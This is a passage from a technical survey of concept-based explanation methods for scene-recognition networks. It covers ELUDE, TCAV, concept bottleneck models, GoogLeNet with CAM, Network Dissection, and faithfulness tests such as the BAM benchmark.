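In the indoor/outdoor explanation, the weights are +2.14 for sky, +1.44 for tree and +0.87 for building, which favour "outdoor", and −1.59 for floor, −1.32 for wall and −0.61 for ceiling, which favour "indoor". A room whose window shows sky and a tree gets 2.14 + 1.44 − 1.59 − 1.32 − 0.61 = 0.06, leaving aside the model's constant. The attribute model barely favours either class for such a photograph because it represents the presence of sky but not the fact that the sky fills only a window.

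The average for the 16 groups is 46.2%, but the results vary widely between groups. The table shows the true positive rate for each group, which is the share of the network's predictions that the attributes reproduced.

| Scene group | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Home/hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings/towns | 93.5% |
| Water/ice/snow | 60.6% |
| Forest/field/jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplace | 14.2% |
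| Shopping/dining | 12.4% |
| Cultural/historical | 6.5% |
| Cabins/gardens/farms | 4.7% |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Seven other groups | 0.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ADE20K's imbalance may be responsible, since the dataset contains more photographs of some groups, such as home/hotel, than of others. The penalty on weights makes this worse because it applies equally to rare and common groups. A weight for a rare group corrects fewer errors, so it is more likely to become zero.

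The high true positive rate for home/hotel is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the measure ignores false positives. A model that labeled every indoor photograph "home/hotel" would score 100% for that group and 0% for the other indoor groups, and the results come close to this pattern. The attribute model may do little more than separate indoor from outdoor scenes, pick out a few distinctive groups and assign the rest to a common one.

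The weights mostly make sense. Buildings and skyscrapers count towards commercial buildings/towns, and shelves towards shopping/dining, while a bed counts against workplace. For indoor sports/leisure, one of the groups at zero, the only attribute with any weight is sky, which counts against the label. Mountains/desert/sky is also at zero. All 112 attributes are objects or parts, so none of them covers the texture of sand or the openness of the view.

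With features alone, 32 dimensions were needed to reproduce the 16-group predictions, and the explanation used 29 attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore expected to need about 3 unnamed dimensions (32 − 29), but performance levelled off only at about 8. They looked at photographs with extreme values along these dimensions and found themes such as castle-like buildings, golf courses and shop windows. Someone could label these themes and add them to the attributes.

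They also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the unnamed part with heatmaps for the whole network. For 21 of the 29 attributes, the whole network's heatmap overlapped more with the object. The exceptions were generally backgrounds such as wall, sky, floor and ceiling. The explanation already included those attributes, but A(x) records only that a wall is present. The network may also use the wall's colour, material or extent, and this information would have to come from the unnamed part.

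For the full set of 365 scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted 121 labels that the network predicted more than 25 times on ADE20K. The attributes never reproduced the network's predictions for 46 of these labels (38%), including berth, arcade and outdoor hotel. They reproduced more than 80% of the predictions for only eight scenes: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. Without knowing the best possible result on this test, one can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the dataset and how much from missing concepts.

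### Agreement with predictions does not show use

The attributes of a scene occur together, so a list of attributes can reproduce a prediction that depends on something else. For example, a network might predict "bedroom" exactly when it detects a bed. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 500 have a bed, and lamps appear in 450 of those and 50 of the others. The rule "if there is a lamp, then bedroom" would match the network's predictions on 900 photographs, although lamps have no effect on them. If the annotators had labelled lamps but not beds, ELUDE would report lamps as the explanation.

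The indoor/outdoor result has the same weakness. Sky, floor and ceiling almost determine whether a photograph was taken indoors, so they would predict the answers of nearly any accurate classifier, whatever evidence it used. The 95.7% shows that the network's answers can be predicted from those attributes. To show that the network relies on sky, one would have to remove the sky from photographs or switch off the units that respond to it.

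*POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022) narrowed the gap somewhat. It produces rules such as "if bed then bedroom", but counts a concept in an image only if the object is present, a filter matched to it is highly active, and the object covers at least half of the active area. The paper's example used a ResNet-18 trained on Places, with a new last layer that distinguished only bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. This model classified 92.4% of images correctly.

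The bed rule applied to 19% of the images, and the network classified 99% of those as bedrooms. A third of the dataset shows bedrooms, so the rule covers just over half of them if Dadvar and colleagues computed it on the whole dataset. The conditions exclude a lamp that no filter responds to, but they could still include a lamp filter that is active without affecting the class score, because the rules rest on correlation between active filters and predictions.

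### How the labelled dataset changes the explanation

In a separate paper, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same Places365 ResNet18 twice, using annotations from ADE20K and from Pascal, another part of Broden. They fitted a sparse linear model on the attributes, much like ELUDE's first stage. The concepts with the largest weights often differed:

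| Scene label | Explained with ADE20K | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both columns use the same network, so the differences come entirely from the photographs and their labels. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a network with images similar to its training data. For a network trained on Places365, that would favour ADE20K.

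TCAV's directions also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts that were common enough in both ADE20K and Pascal, the researchers compared the directions learned from each dataset. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08. The two directions for "ceiling", among the better matches, had a similarity of 0.27. Most of the directions still detected their concept well.

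Two nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same concept if a network represents it more than once. Suppose units 1 and 2 both respond to every ceiling, and their weights for some scene label are 1 and −1. A classifier trained on one dataset might use only unit 1, and a classifier trained on the other only unit 2. Both would find every ceiling, but TCAV results would suggest that ceilings raise the class score if we used the first direction, and lower it if we used the second. Adding a ceiling to the photograph would activate both units and leave the class score unchanged. When two directions have low similarity, we should therefore check whether their TCAV scores differ too. We could also test each direction on the images used to train the other.

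Ramaswamy and colleagues also object that many concepts are harder to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. In one experiment, the explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognised these objects and inferred the room from them. However, the concept classifiers used features from an ImageNet network, while the scene results came from a network trained on Places365, which gave the scenes an advantage. The ablation results also suggest that a network does not need to detect each object reliably.

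These explanations can also be too long. One explanation of "bedroom" had 37 concepts, from bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) to flower (−0.1). In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation had 8, and 56.8% when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. With 8 concepts, participants predicted the network's output correctly 64.8% of the time, hardly better than the 60.0% when they saw example images instead.

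### Finding directions without labels

In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) search for directions first and name them afterwards. They reason that a patch of an image usually shows only one of several mutually exclusive things, such as a car, a plane or sky, so with the right set of directions, each position in the feature maps should activate only a few of them.

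The method looks for a rotation of the layer's space that has this property. If x(p) is the vector of activations at position p, direction qᵢ responds with

yᵢ(p) = σ((qᵢ · x(p) − bᵢ) / Mᵢ),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, bᵢ is a threshold and Mᵢ controls how sharply the response rises. Dividing by the sum of all the responses gives shares ρᵢ(p), and the method minimises their entropy,

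−Σᵢ ρᵢ(p) log₂ ρᵢ(p),

averaged over all positions. If one direction is active, the entropy is 0, and if two are equally active, it is 1 bit.

Low entropy does not guarantee strong responses, because responses of 0.03 and 0 have the same shares as responses of 0.9 and 0. A further term therefore rewards strong responses. A second penalises directions that almost never respond, and a third encourages a clear margin between active and inactive positions. Without the second term, the new directions for a ResNet18 trained on Places365 matched labelled concepts much worse than the network's original units did on one of the two measures.

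These measures use the IoU between each direction's active areas and its best-matching Broden concept. The first equals the sum of the IoU values over all directions. The second counts each concept only once, at its highest IoU. With all the terms included, the new directions did better than the original units on both measures, for the ResNet18 and for an AlexNet trained on Places365.

The unsupervised directions had a higher total IoU than the supervised directions from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, but the supervised ones covered more distinct concepts, especially in the ResNet18. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that the supervised method assigns one direction to each concept, while theirs may find several for the same concept. The supervised method also had more directions, 660 compared with 512 for the unsupervised method.

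The 512 new directions are perpendicular and span the whole space, so they can express a class's weight vector w exactly, with a coefficient s = w · q for each direction q and no remainder. This would not by itself explain more of the network, because directions without a convincing name would account for what was previously the remainder.

The assumption of sparse responses fits objects better than global properties. If a direction for "indoors" were active at every position, alongside a direction for whatever object was there, it would add about 1 bit of entropy at each one. The method therefore tends to avoid such a direction even if the network uses it. Requiring perpendicular directions also works poorly for concepts that go together. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle a car and its doors, for example.

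### Classifiers that must use named concepts

All of these methods explain a network after its training. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a list of named concepts first. Its last layer computes the class scores from that list alone, so one can read off each concept's contribution.

ScenarioNet, introduced in *Scenarios* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2018), is an early scene classifier that splits its predictions into named concepts. The concepts are groups of objects that often occur together, such as shower, bathtub and shampoo. The same object can belong to several groups. For example, a screen can appear with a keyboard as a computer monitor or with a cable box as a television.

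To find the groups, Daniels and Metaxas record the objects in each training image in a table A of ones and zeros, and approximate it with two smaller tables:

A ≈ min(WH, 1).

W lists how strongly each object belongs to each group, and H lists how strongly each group is present in each image. The limit of 1 means that an object in two groups still counts as present only once. A VGG-16 then learns to predict the columns of H from photographs, and a linear classifier turns these predictions into a scene label. The classifier's weights can be negative, so the presence of a group can count against a label.

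The table compares ScenarioNet with an ordinary VGG-16, a VGG-16 whose last feature layer is equally narrow but has unnamed features, and a classifier that uses individual objects. The datasets had 15, 31 and 67 scene classes.

| Model | Values passed to the classifier | SUN RGB-D | ADE20K | MIT Indoor 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 53.1% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
| Narrow VGG-16 | 25 / 70 / 70 | 45.8% | 78.7% | 72.2% |
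| Individual objects | 55 / 193 / 166 | 48.3% | 72.6% | 61.9% |
| ScenarioNet | 25 / 70 / 70 | 52.0% | 79.4% | 72.5% |

Naming the values did not reduce accuracy compared with the equally narrow network. Accuracy was slightly lower than the full VGG-16's on two datasets, including ADE20K, where the difference was about 12 of 775 test images. It was 6.7 points lower on MIT Indoor 67, where only about a fifth of the training images had object labels. ScenarioNet also classified scenes better than a method based on individual objects on all three datasets. This may be because its groups of objects preserve context, but only ScenarioNet learned to recognise objects and scenes together.

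Later classifiers relax or extend the idea. *EnTri* (Aminimehr, Molaei and Cambria, 2023) combines three kinds of evidence: the pixels, a map of which object occupies each region, and counts of the objects. It reached 87.69% on MIT Indoor 67 and 75.56% on SUN397, and it explains its predictions in words as well as pictures. It is not a strict bottleneck, because the pixel branch can contribute evidence that doesn't correspond to a named concept.

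Newer bottleneck models often don't use human concept annotations. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) arranges its concepts in two levels and uses four training datasets, including Places365. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that a small set of selected concepts matched the accuracy of an unrestricted network on most of six datasets. The exceptions it names are datasets of dogs and skin lesions, where accuracy was lower but within two points.

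High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean what their names suggest. If the value for "bed" can be 0.61 or 0.64, the small difference may encode other information about the scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues used ELUDE to test for this in a bottleneck model for 200 bird species. Using the birds' true attributes, ELUDE reproduced only 29.4% of the model's predictions, little more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18. Adding eight unnamed dimensions raised the bottleneck model's figure to over 80%. On average, only two of the ten most important attributes for a species in the model's own weights were also among the top ten in ELUDE's explanation.

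These results suggest that the model's attribute values encoded much more than whether each attribute was present. The 29.4% figure probably overstates the problem, because ELUDE had only about 17 photographs per species from which to learn the link between attributes and predictions.

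## What Inception networks show

GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, ends in average pooling, so CAM works on it directly. It also applies filters of several sizes side by side, which might help with scenes whose evidence ranges from a lamp to a whole wall.

Most interpretability research on Inception networks uses versions trained on ImageNet's object labels. Examples include activation atlases, which are large maps of pictures showing what a layer responds to, and ACE, which groups similar pieces of a class's photographs into candidate concepts. A finding about such a network may be due to the Inception architecture, the object labels, or both. Determining which requires comparisons that change only the architecture or only the training data.

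### The Inception module

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built GoogLeNet mainly from nine modules. Each module sends the same feature maps down four branches and stacks the results, and the next layer receives the whole stack. The first module takes in 192 maps of 28 by 28 values:

| Branch | What it does | Maps it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | applies 1×1 filters | 64 |
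| 3×3 | reduces the input to 96 maps with 1×1 filters, then applies 3×3 filters | 128 |
| 5×5 | reduces the input to 16 maps with 1×1 filters, then applies 5×5 filters | 32 |
| Pooling | keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, then applies 1×1 filters | 32 |

A 1×1 filter combines the 192 values at a single position, while larger filters also include neighbouring positions. The reductions save computation. Without one, the 32 filters in the 5×5 branch would need 5 · 5 · 192 · 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 values to 16 first cuts this to 192 · 16 + 5 · 5 · 16 · 32 = 15,872, about a tenth as many. GoogLeNet has one twelfth of AlexNet's weights, mainly because it uses average pooling in place of the large fully connected layers that contain most of AlexNet's weights.

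The last two modules work on a 7×7 grid. A 5×5 filter at the centre of the grid draws on 25 of the 49 positions, so it could respond to a bed on one side of a room together with a wardrobe on the other. A 1×1 filter draws on one position and could respond to the weave of a carpet. But one can't infer from a unit's branch how large a feature it responds to, because each module stacks the outputs of its branches. Even a 1×1 filter in a late module receives values that earlier 3×3 and 5×5 filters produced.

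Szegedy's group wanted the network to process visual information at several scales and then combine it. They expected the larger filters to become more important in later modules, where features are more abstract and more spread out. But in GoogLeNet, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches supply 62.5% of the maps in the first module and only 50% in the last. The group also cautions that the network's success may not be due to the principles behind its design.

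### Mixed filter sizes on aerial scenes

The 2017 study *What do We Learn by Semantic Scene Understanding for Remote Sensing imagery* tested the filter sizes directly. Its researchers trained GoogLeNet on aerial photographs from 22 scene classes and compared it with three variants, using the same photographs for all four networks. In each variant, the main filters of every module had the same size.

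| Filter sizes in each module | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 83.3% |
| 1×1 only | 68.6% |
| 3×3 only | 77.6% |
| 5×5 only | 78.2% |

Ten volunteers had also rated how complex the scenes looked. Mixed sizes helped most with complex classes, such as railway stations and commercial districts, and raised accuracy by more than 30% in some of them. Accuracy on simple classes, such as desert and meadow, was highest with one of the smaller sizes. This is plausible because a small patch of sand is enough to identify a desert, whereas a railway station combines tracks, platforms and large roofs.

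Larger filters have more weights, which could explain why 5×5 filters did better than 1×1. But the mixture did better than 5×5 even though it has fewer weights for the same number of filters. The advantage of 5.1 percentage points is modest. Another version of GoogLeNet in the same paper reached 91.8%, so other choices about the network and its training mattered more than the mixture of sizes.

The researchers used that second version, which has average pooling and no auxiliary classifiers, to make CAM heatmaps for 20 photographs per class. In 15 of the 22 classes, 80% of the heatmaps highlighted several objects, but in some others fewer than half did. For one photograph of a beach, the heatmap for the correct label covered the sand, the coast and the waves, while the heatmap for "port", the network's second choice, concentrated on the water and its edge. This difference suggests that the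 sand helped to separate the labels. The percentages are weaker evidence, because aerial photographs contain so many objects that even a random heatmap would often cover several.

In another example, covering the trees along an avenue changed the network's label to "river bridge", and the new heatmap concentrated on the road. The network apparently needed the trees and the road together. However, the patch covering the trees may itself have affected the result, as can happen whenever a region is covered.

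### Average pooling and heatmaps

Szegedy and colleagues replaced their network's fully connected layers with average pooling, which improved top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.6 percentage points. They added a single linear layer after the pooling so that others could easily adapt the network to new labels. Although they didn't choose average pooling to make the network easier to explain, CAM requires only the pooling and the linear layer that follows it.

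The original GoogLeNet gives a coarse heatmap of 7 by 7 cells. In the paper that introduced CAM, Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the last two Inception modules and the pooling before them, which left a grid of 14 by 14. They added a layer of 1,024 filters of size 3×3, followed by global average pooling (GAP), and trained the resulting network, GoogLeNet-GAP, on ImageNet.

| Network | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 localisation error |
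|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 49.3% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| The same with max pooling | 35.6% | 45.3% |

An image counts towards the localisation error if none of five attempts gives both the correct label and a box that fits the object. The finer grid reduced this error even though the network became a worse classifier. Average pooling did better than max pooling, as Zhou's group had predicted, but only by 2.3 points.

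This test can't show whether the heatmaps are better for scenes, because it requires an object to draw a box around. For scenes, Zhou and colleagues could only compare the features. A linear classifier reached 51.7% accuracy on SUN397 with features from the original GoogLeNet and 51.3% with features from GoogLeNet-GAP, so the single new layer was about as useful for recognising scenes as the two modules it replaced.

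### Scene labels explained with object-trained features

Zhou and colleagues also used GoogLeNet-GAP to search for informative objects in ten SUN scene categories. To compute the CAMs, they replaced the original class weights with the weights of the new scene classifiers.

For dining rooms and bathrooms, the paper lists the six objects that appear most often in the photographs beside the six that most often overlap with the highlighted regions. The comparison is useful because an object can be common without helping to identify the scene, as with walls, which appear in nearly every bathroom but also in the other rooms.

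The experiment used the same photographs to train the classifiers and to make the heatmaps. Each classifier had 1,024 features and only 4,675 photographs, so some highlighted regions may reflect peculiarities of this collection. Even with more photographs, a linear classifier could only reweight the features it receives, and these features had developed to recognise objects. It isn't surprising, then, that the heatmaps highlighted objects. A GoogLeNet trained on scenes might have relied more on layout or texture.

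Features trained on objects do, however, carry information beyond the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to human actions, which, like scenes, don't correspond to a single object. The heatmap for "cleaning the floor" highlighted the mop, and the one for "cooking" highlighted the pan and bowl. They also trained a classifier using 350 street photographs that contained text as positive examples and outdoor scenes as negative examples. Its heatmaps highlighted the text, although nobody had marked where it was.

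The same paper looks inside one scene-trained network, but it is a modified AlexNet. The units with the largest weights for "classroom" responded to blackboards, chairs and tables, and those for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. Zhou and colleagues compare such a network to a bag of words, in which each unit contributes a word and the arrangement doesn't matter. Average pooling encourages this because it discards positions. A single unit may still encode some of the arrangement, because its receptive field can cover much of the image.

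### Architecture against training data

The comparison of fixed features by Zhou and colleagues in the Places paper can also separate the effects of architecture and training data. These are the results for two sets of scenes:

| Architecture | SUN397, Places365 features | SUN397, ImageNet features | MIT Indoor 67, Places365 features | MIT Indoor 67, ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.1% | 42.6% | 70.7% | 56.8% |
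| GoogLeNet | 58.4% | 43.9% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| VGG | 63.2% | 48.3% | 76.5% | 64.9% |

Within each row, the two kinds of features come from the same architecture, and training on scenes adds 11.7 to 15.0 points. Moving from AlexNet to GoogLeNet within a column, where the training data is the same, adds 1.3 to 2.7 points. On these figures, training data matters far more than whether a network has Inception modules.

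The CAM paper gives different figures for an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet: 51.7% on SUN397 instead of 43.9%, and 66.6% on MIT Indoor 67 instead of 59.5%. The two papers agree on AlexNet to the second decimal place, so the discrepancy probably comes from which copy of GoogLeNet was used or how its features were extracted. The higher figures change the conclusion considerably, because with them scene training adds only 6.7 points to GoogLeNet on each dataset, while switching from AlexNet to GoogLeNet adds 9.1 and 9.8 points when both are trained on objects. Scene training helps with either set of figures, but these experiments don't settle whether it helps more than a better architecture.

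Accuracies on the networks' own labels suggest that GoogLeNet's design improves classification less for scenes than for objects. Its top-1 accuracy was 10.7 points higher than AlexNet's on ImageNet, 5.5 points higher on Places205, and only 0.3 points higher on Places365 (53.6% against 53.3%). Ambiguous scene labels may limit how much any architecture can improve accuracy. But the gains on the two Places datasets differ too much for either figure to be reliable alone.

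### Concept detectors in GoogLeNet

Network Dissection, which matches units to labelled concepts, can be used to make a similar comparison of what units respond to. Bau and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of several networks and counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in each. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes (Places) had more than networks trained on objects (ImageNet). But in Gale and colleagues' bus test, the object-trained GoogLeNet had more units labelled "bus" than the scene-trained one.

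GoogLeNet's lead over AlexNet may come largely from its width rather than its parallel filters. Its last module has 1,024 units, while AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256, and more units give more chances to match a concept. To test this, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened the last convolutional layer to 768 units and added average pooling. After training on Places365, this network had many more detectors than the standard AlexNet and detected more concepts, although its accuracy was 0.5 points lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, hardly raised the number of different concepts detected.

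The experiment kept the training data fixed but changed the width and the pooling together, so either could explain GoogLeNet's lead over AlexNet. Width can't explain the whole ranking, because VGG, with half as many units as GoogLeNet, detected more concepts.

Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the units' values during training, to an AlexNet trained on Places205. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. Yet ResNet, which also uses batch normalisation, came first in the ranking, so the effect of one component in AlexNet doesn't predict how a whole architecture will compare with others.

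Bau and colleagues also published pictures of units from a GoogLeNet trained on Places365. Some of the units that best matched a concept responded to a broader category. One unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to jets and other white, rounded shapes. An explanation that labeled the second unit "airplane" could easily mislead a reader about a photograph of a street, where the unit might respond to a white van.

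Another kind of picture shows what a network associates with an entire scene label. For the Places paper, Zhou and colleagues used a generative network to create images that maximized a class score. The image for "bus station" contained buses on a road, and the one for "campsite" contained tents surrounded by forest. These images came from an AlexNet, but Zhou and colleagues report similar results for the other networks trained on Places365, including a GoogLeNet. The images suggest that both objects and their surroundings contribute to the score. However, the generative network had learned what natural images look like, so it may have added some of the surroundings.

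### Separate directions for reading and writing a concept

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) compare a scene-trained network with an Inception network by looking for concept directions in both. They argue that each concept needs two directions. The decoding direction is used to measure how much of the concept is present at a position. The network's activations change along the encoding direction when there is more of the concept.

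Suppose the activations x at one position are a mixture of a concept and something unrelated:

x = αs + βd,

where s is the encoding direction, α is the amount of the concept, and βd is the unrelated part. A decoding direction w reads α correctly if w · s = 1 and w · d = 0, because then w · x = α.

Let s = (1, 0) stand for beds and d = (1, 1) for wood. A patch with 3 units of bed and 2 units of wood has the activations 3 · (1, 0) + 2 · (1, 1) = (5, 2). The dot product of these activations with w = (1, −1) is 5 − 2 = 3, the correct amount of bed. The dot product with s is 5, because it also includes the 2 units of wood.

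The distinction matters for methods such as TCAV, which train a classifier to find a direction and then measure how the class score changes along it. In the example, moving by (1, −1) adds 2 units of bed and removes 1 unit of wood, since 2 · (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). A test along this decoding direction would therefore mix the effect of more bed with the effect of less wood.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the decoding directions without labels, much as in their 2023 method, but no longer require the directions to be perpendicular. They estimate each encoding direction from how the activations vary with the reading z = w · x:

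s = cov(x, z) / var(z),

using only positions where the detector finds the concept. Including the other positions would introduce a bias, because the absence of one object often goes with the presence of another.

The method also uses the rest of the network to guide its search for directions. It shifts an image's activations to a point where every concept detector is on the boundary between "present" and "absent", then passes them through the remaining layers. It favours directions that make the resulting class probabilities as even as possible. The reasoning is that if the directions capture what the network uses, removing all clear evidence about the concepts should leave no label clearly more probable than the others. In one version the activations can move in any direction, and in the other they can move only along the encoding directions.

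To check that the two directions in a pair belong together, Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images to increase a detector's reading and recorded how the activations changed. In a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this change.

### ResNet18 on scenes and Inception-v3 on objects

The 2025 paper studies five networks, including a ResNet18 trained on Places365 and an Inception-v3, a later and larger relative of GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. The table compares the original units in each network's last convolutional layer with an equal number of learned directions, from the version that lets activations move freely. The concept names come from Network Dissection, using Broden. Coverage is the share of image patches for which at least one detector is active. Precision is the average share of a detector's selected patches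 that contain its concept, and recall is the average share of the concept's patches that it selects.

| Network | Detectors | Coverage | Active detectors per patch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Places365 | 512 units | 49% | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 512 learned directions | 86% | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2,048 units | 63% | 10.29 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
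| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2,048 learned directions | 86% | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The learned directions covered more patches than the original units in both networks and were more precise. Recall remained low, so a detector's failure to activate is poor evidence that its concept is absent.

The two networks differ in architecture and training data, so the table alone can't explain the differences in their results. But Inception-v3 has over ten active units per patch largely because it has four times as many units as ResNet18. At ResNet18's rate of activity, Inception-v3's 2,048 units would give about 7.2 active units per patch.

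The precision of the original units was 0.58 for VGG16 and 0.56 for EfficientNet, almost the same as for Inception-v3, although these three ImageNet networks have very different architectures. The higher precision for ResNet18 may therefore be due to its training on scenes. But it is the only scene-trained network of the five, and Broden contains many ordinary scenes, which probably favours it. For the learned directions, precision varied widely among the ImageNet networks, from 0.61 for VGG16 to 0.85 for Inception-v3, so the architecture affects how well the method works.

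The researchers also measured the directions' influence on the predictions by moving the activations along each direction and recording how consistently each class's probability rose or fell. They averaged the results over all directions and classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned directions scored 0.61 in ResNet18 and 0.94 in Inception-v3, compared with 0.69 and 0.95 for the original units. A direction that represents only beds should affect a few classes, while one that mixes beds, windows and sky may affect many, so a lower score isn't necessarily a fault. The measure records only whether the probability went up or down, so a high score doesn't imply a large effect.

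### Explaining a scene with other scenes

Network Dissection gave many of ResNet18's units names that are themselves scene labels, matching 269 of the 512 original units to whole scenes and only 107 to objects. For the learned directions, the counts were 236 scenes and about 128 objects. In the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, by contrast, people described far more units as responding to objects than to scenes. The units in ResNet18's last convolutional layer may already combine objects and layout into evidence for a type of place, because their averaged outputs feed directly into the class scores.

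Such units could represent global properties that object detectors miss, but their names don't explain much. In an example from Doumanoglou and colleagues, the network correctly labelled a photograph "baseball field". The concepts that contributed most included "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", both scene labels. These names may accurately describe what the directions detect, but they don't show whether the network relied on the grass, the white lines or the shape of the field.

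The method behind this example can do something that ordinary heatmaps can't. The contribution of concept i at position p to class c is

(w_c · sᵢ) · (vᵢ(p) − vᵢ⁰(p)),

where w_c is the class's weight vector, vᵢ(p) is the amount of the concept in the image, and vᵢ⁰(p) is the amount in a baseline for which the concept detectors are undecided. If a concept counts against the label and the image contains less of it than the baseline, both factors are negative and the contribution is positive. An explanation can thus credit "bedroom" with the absence of cars. In the baseball example, the absence of a train and of a forest road were among the strongest contributions.

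The contributions accounted for nearly all of the class score of 19.7, leaving only 0.28 unexplained. The small remainder is unsurprising because, as with the 2023 method, having as many directions as dimensions leaves little room for one. The sum also includes a correction for imperfect learning of the directions. This correction reversed the sign of the contribution for several concepts, including train, grass and sky. Doumanoglou and colleagues note that many of these contributions were small before the correction. Even so, the claim about the missing train depends on the correction as well as on what the detectors found.

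Changing the concepts inside the network provided stronger evidence. A photograph of a house with a road in front received the label "driveway" with a probability of 69%. Replacing the encoding of the road with that of a building changed the label to "apartment building", with a probability of 22%. Keeping the road and replacing the house with an airplane changed it to "runway", at 57%. This method avoids grey patches and inpainted regions, although the altered activations may not correspond to any real photograph. The second edit shows that the same road can support different scene labels depending on what is beside it.

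## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the network used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. This is hard to test because nobody has a full list of what the network used. Researchers instead create situations in which they know part of the answer, for example by pasting an object that can't affect the label into an image or by scrambling the network's weights.

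### Why an outline doesn't work for a scene

For object labels, the usual check is whether a heatmap falls inside the object's outline or a box around it. One version, top-K intersection, takes the K pixels with the highest values and computes

(number of these pixels inside the outline) / K.

A random heatmap's average score equals the share of the image that the outline covers. If a dog fills 20% of a photograph, a random heatmap gets about 0.20, and one that marks only the dog gets 1. If a field fills 90%, a random heatmap already gets about 0.90.

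Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, included random heatmaps in a comparison of explanation methods on aerial photographs. On one dataset, Grad-CAM had a top-K intersection of 0.74, while random heatmaps scored 0.59. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Grad-CAM's result is (0.74 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.37. This correction helps when the relevant region is large, but it is undefined when the region fills the whole image, as a desert can, because every heatmap then scores 1.

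### Pasting in an object that can't matter

In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) found a way to know at least which part of a scene was unimportant. Their benchmark, later renamed BAM, consists of composite photographs with two labels each. They cut objects such as dogs out of photographs in COCO, a dataset of everyday objects outlined by annotators, and pasted them at random positions into scenes from MiniPlaces, a smaller version of Places. The objects were between a third and a half the size of the scene image. The dataset has 100,000 images covering ten object classes and ten scene classes, and every kind of object is equally common in every kind of scene.

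They then trained two ResNet50 networks on the same images, starting from the same ImageNet weights. One network learned the object labels and the other the scene labels. Since a dog is as likely to appear in a bamboo forest as anywhere else, it gives the scene network no information about the label. Accuracy on test images confirmed that each network had learned to ignore what the other one used:

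| What the image shows | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Yang and Kim still had the original photograph, so they could remove the object from a scene without using a grey patch or an inpainter.

If a heatmap for the scene network highlights the dog, this is a false positive attribution: it assigns importance to something that mattered little or nothing to the network. To measure how often this happens, let g(f, x) be the average value that a heatmap for network f gives to the object's pixels in image x, counting only positive values. Yang and Kim define three scores:

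- The model contrast score is the average of g(object network, x) minus the average of g(scene network, x). It should be high, because the dog matters to one network and not to the other.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images for which g(scene network, x) is lower with the dog than without it. Without the dog, g covers the same pixels, which now show part of the scene.
- The input independence rate is the share of images for which g changes by less than 10% when one adds a patch that leaves the network's output almost unchanged.

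Here is an invented example with two heatmap methods and one image of a dog in a bamboo forest. Method B simply traces edges.

| Average value in the dog's region | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Object network | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Scene network, with the dog | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Scene network, without the dog | 0.40 | 0.30 |

For this image, method A has a model contrast of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and method B has a contrast of 0. Method A counts as a success for the input dependence rate because 0.10 is less than 0.40, and method B counts as a failure.

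The patch for the third score comes from an optimisation. Starting from a picture of a dog, a program looks for the patch δ that minimises

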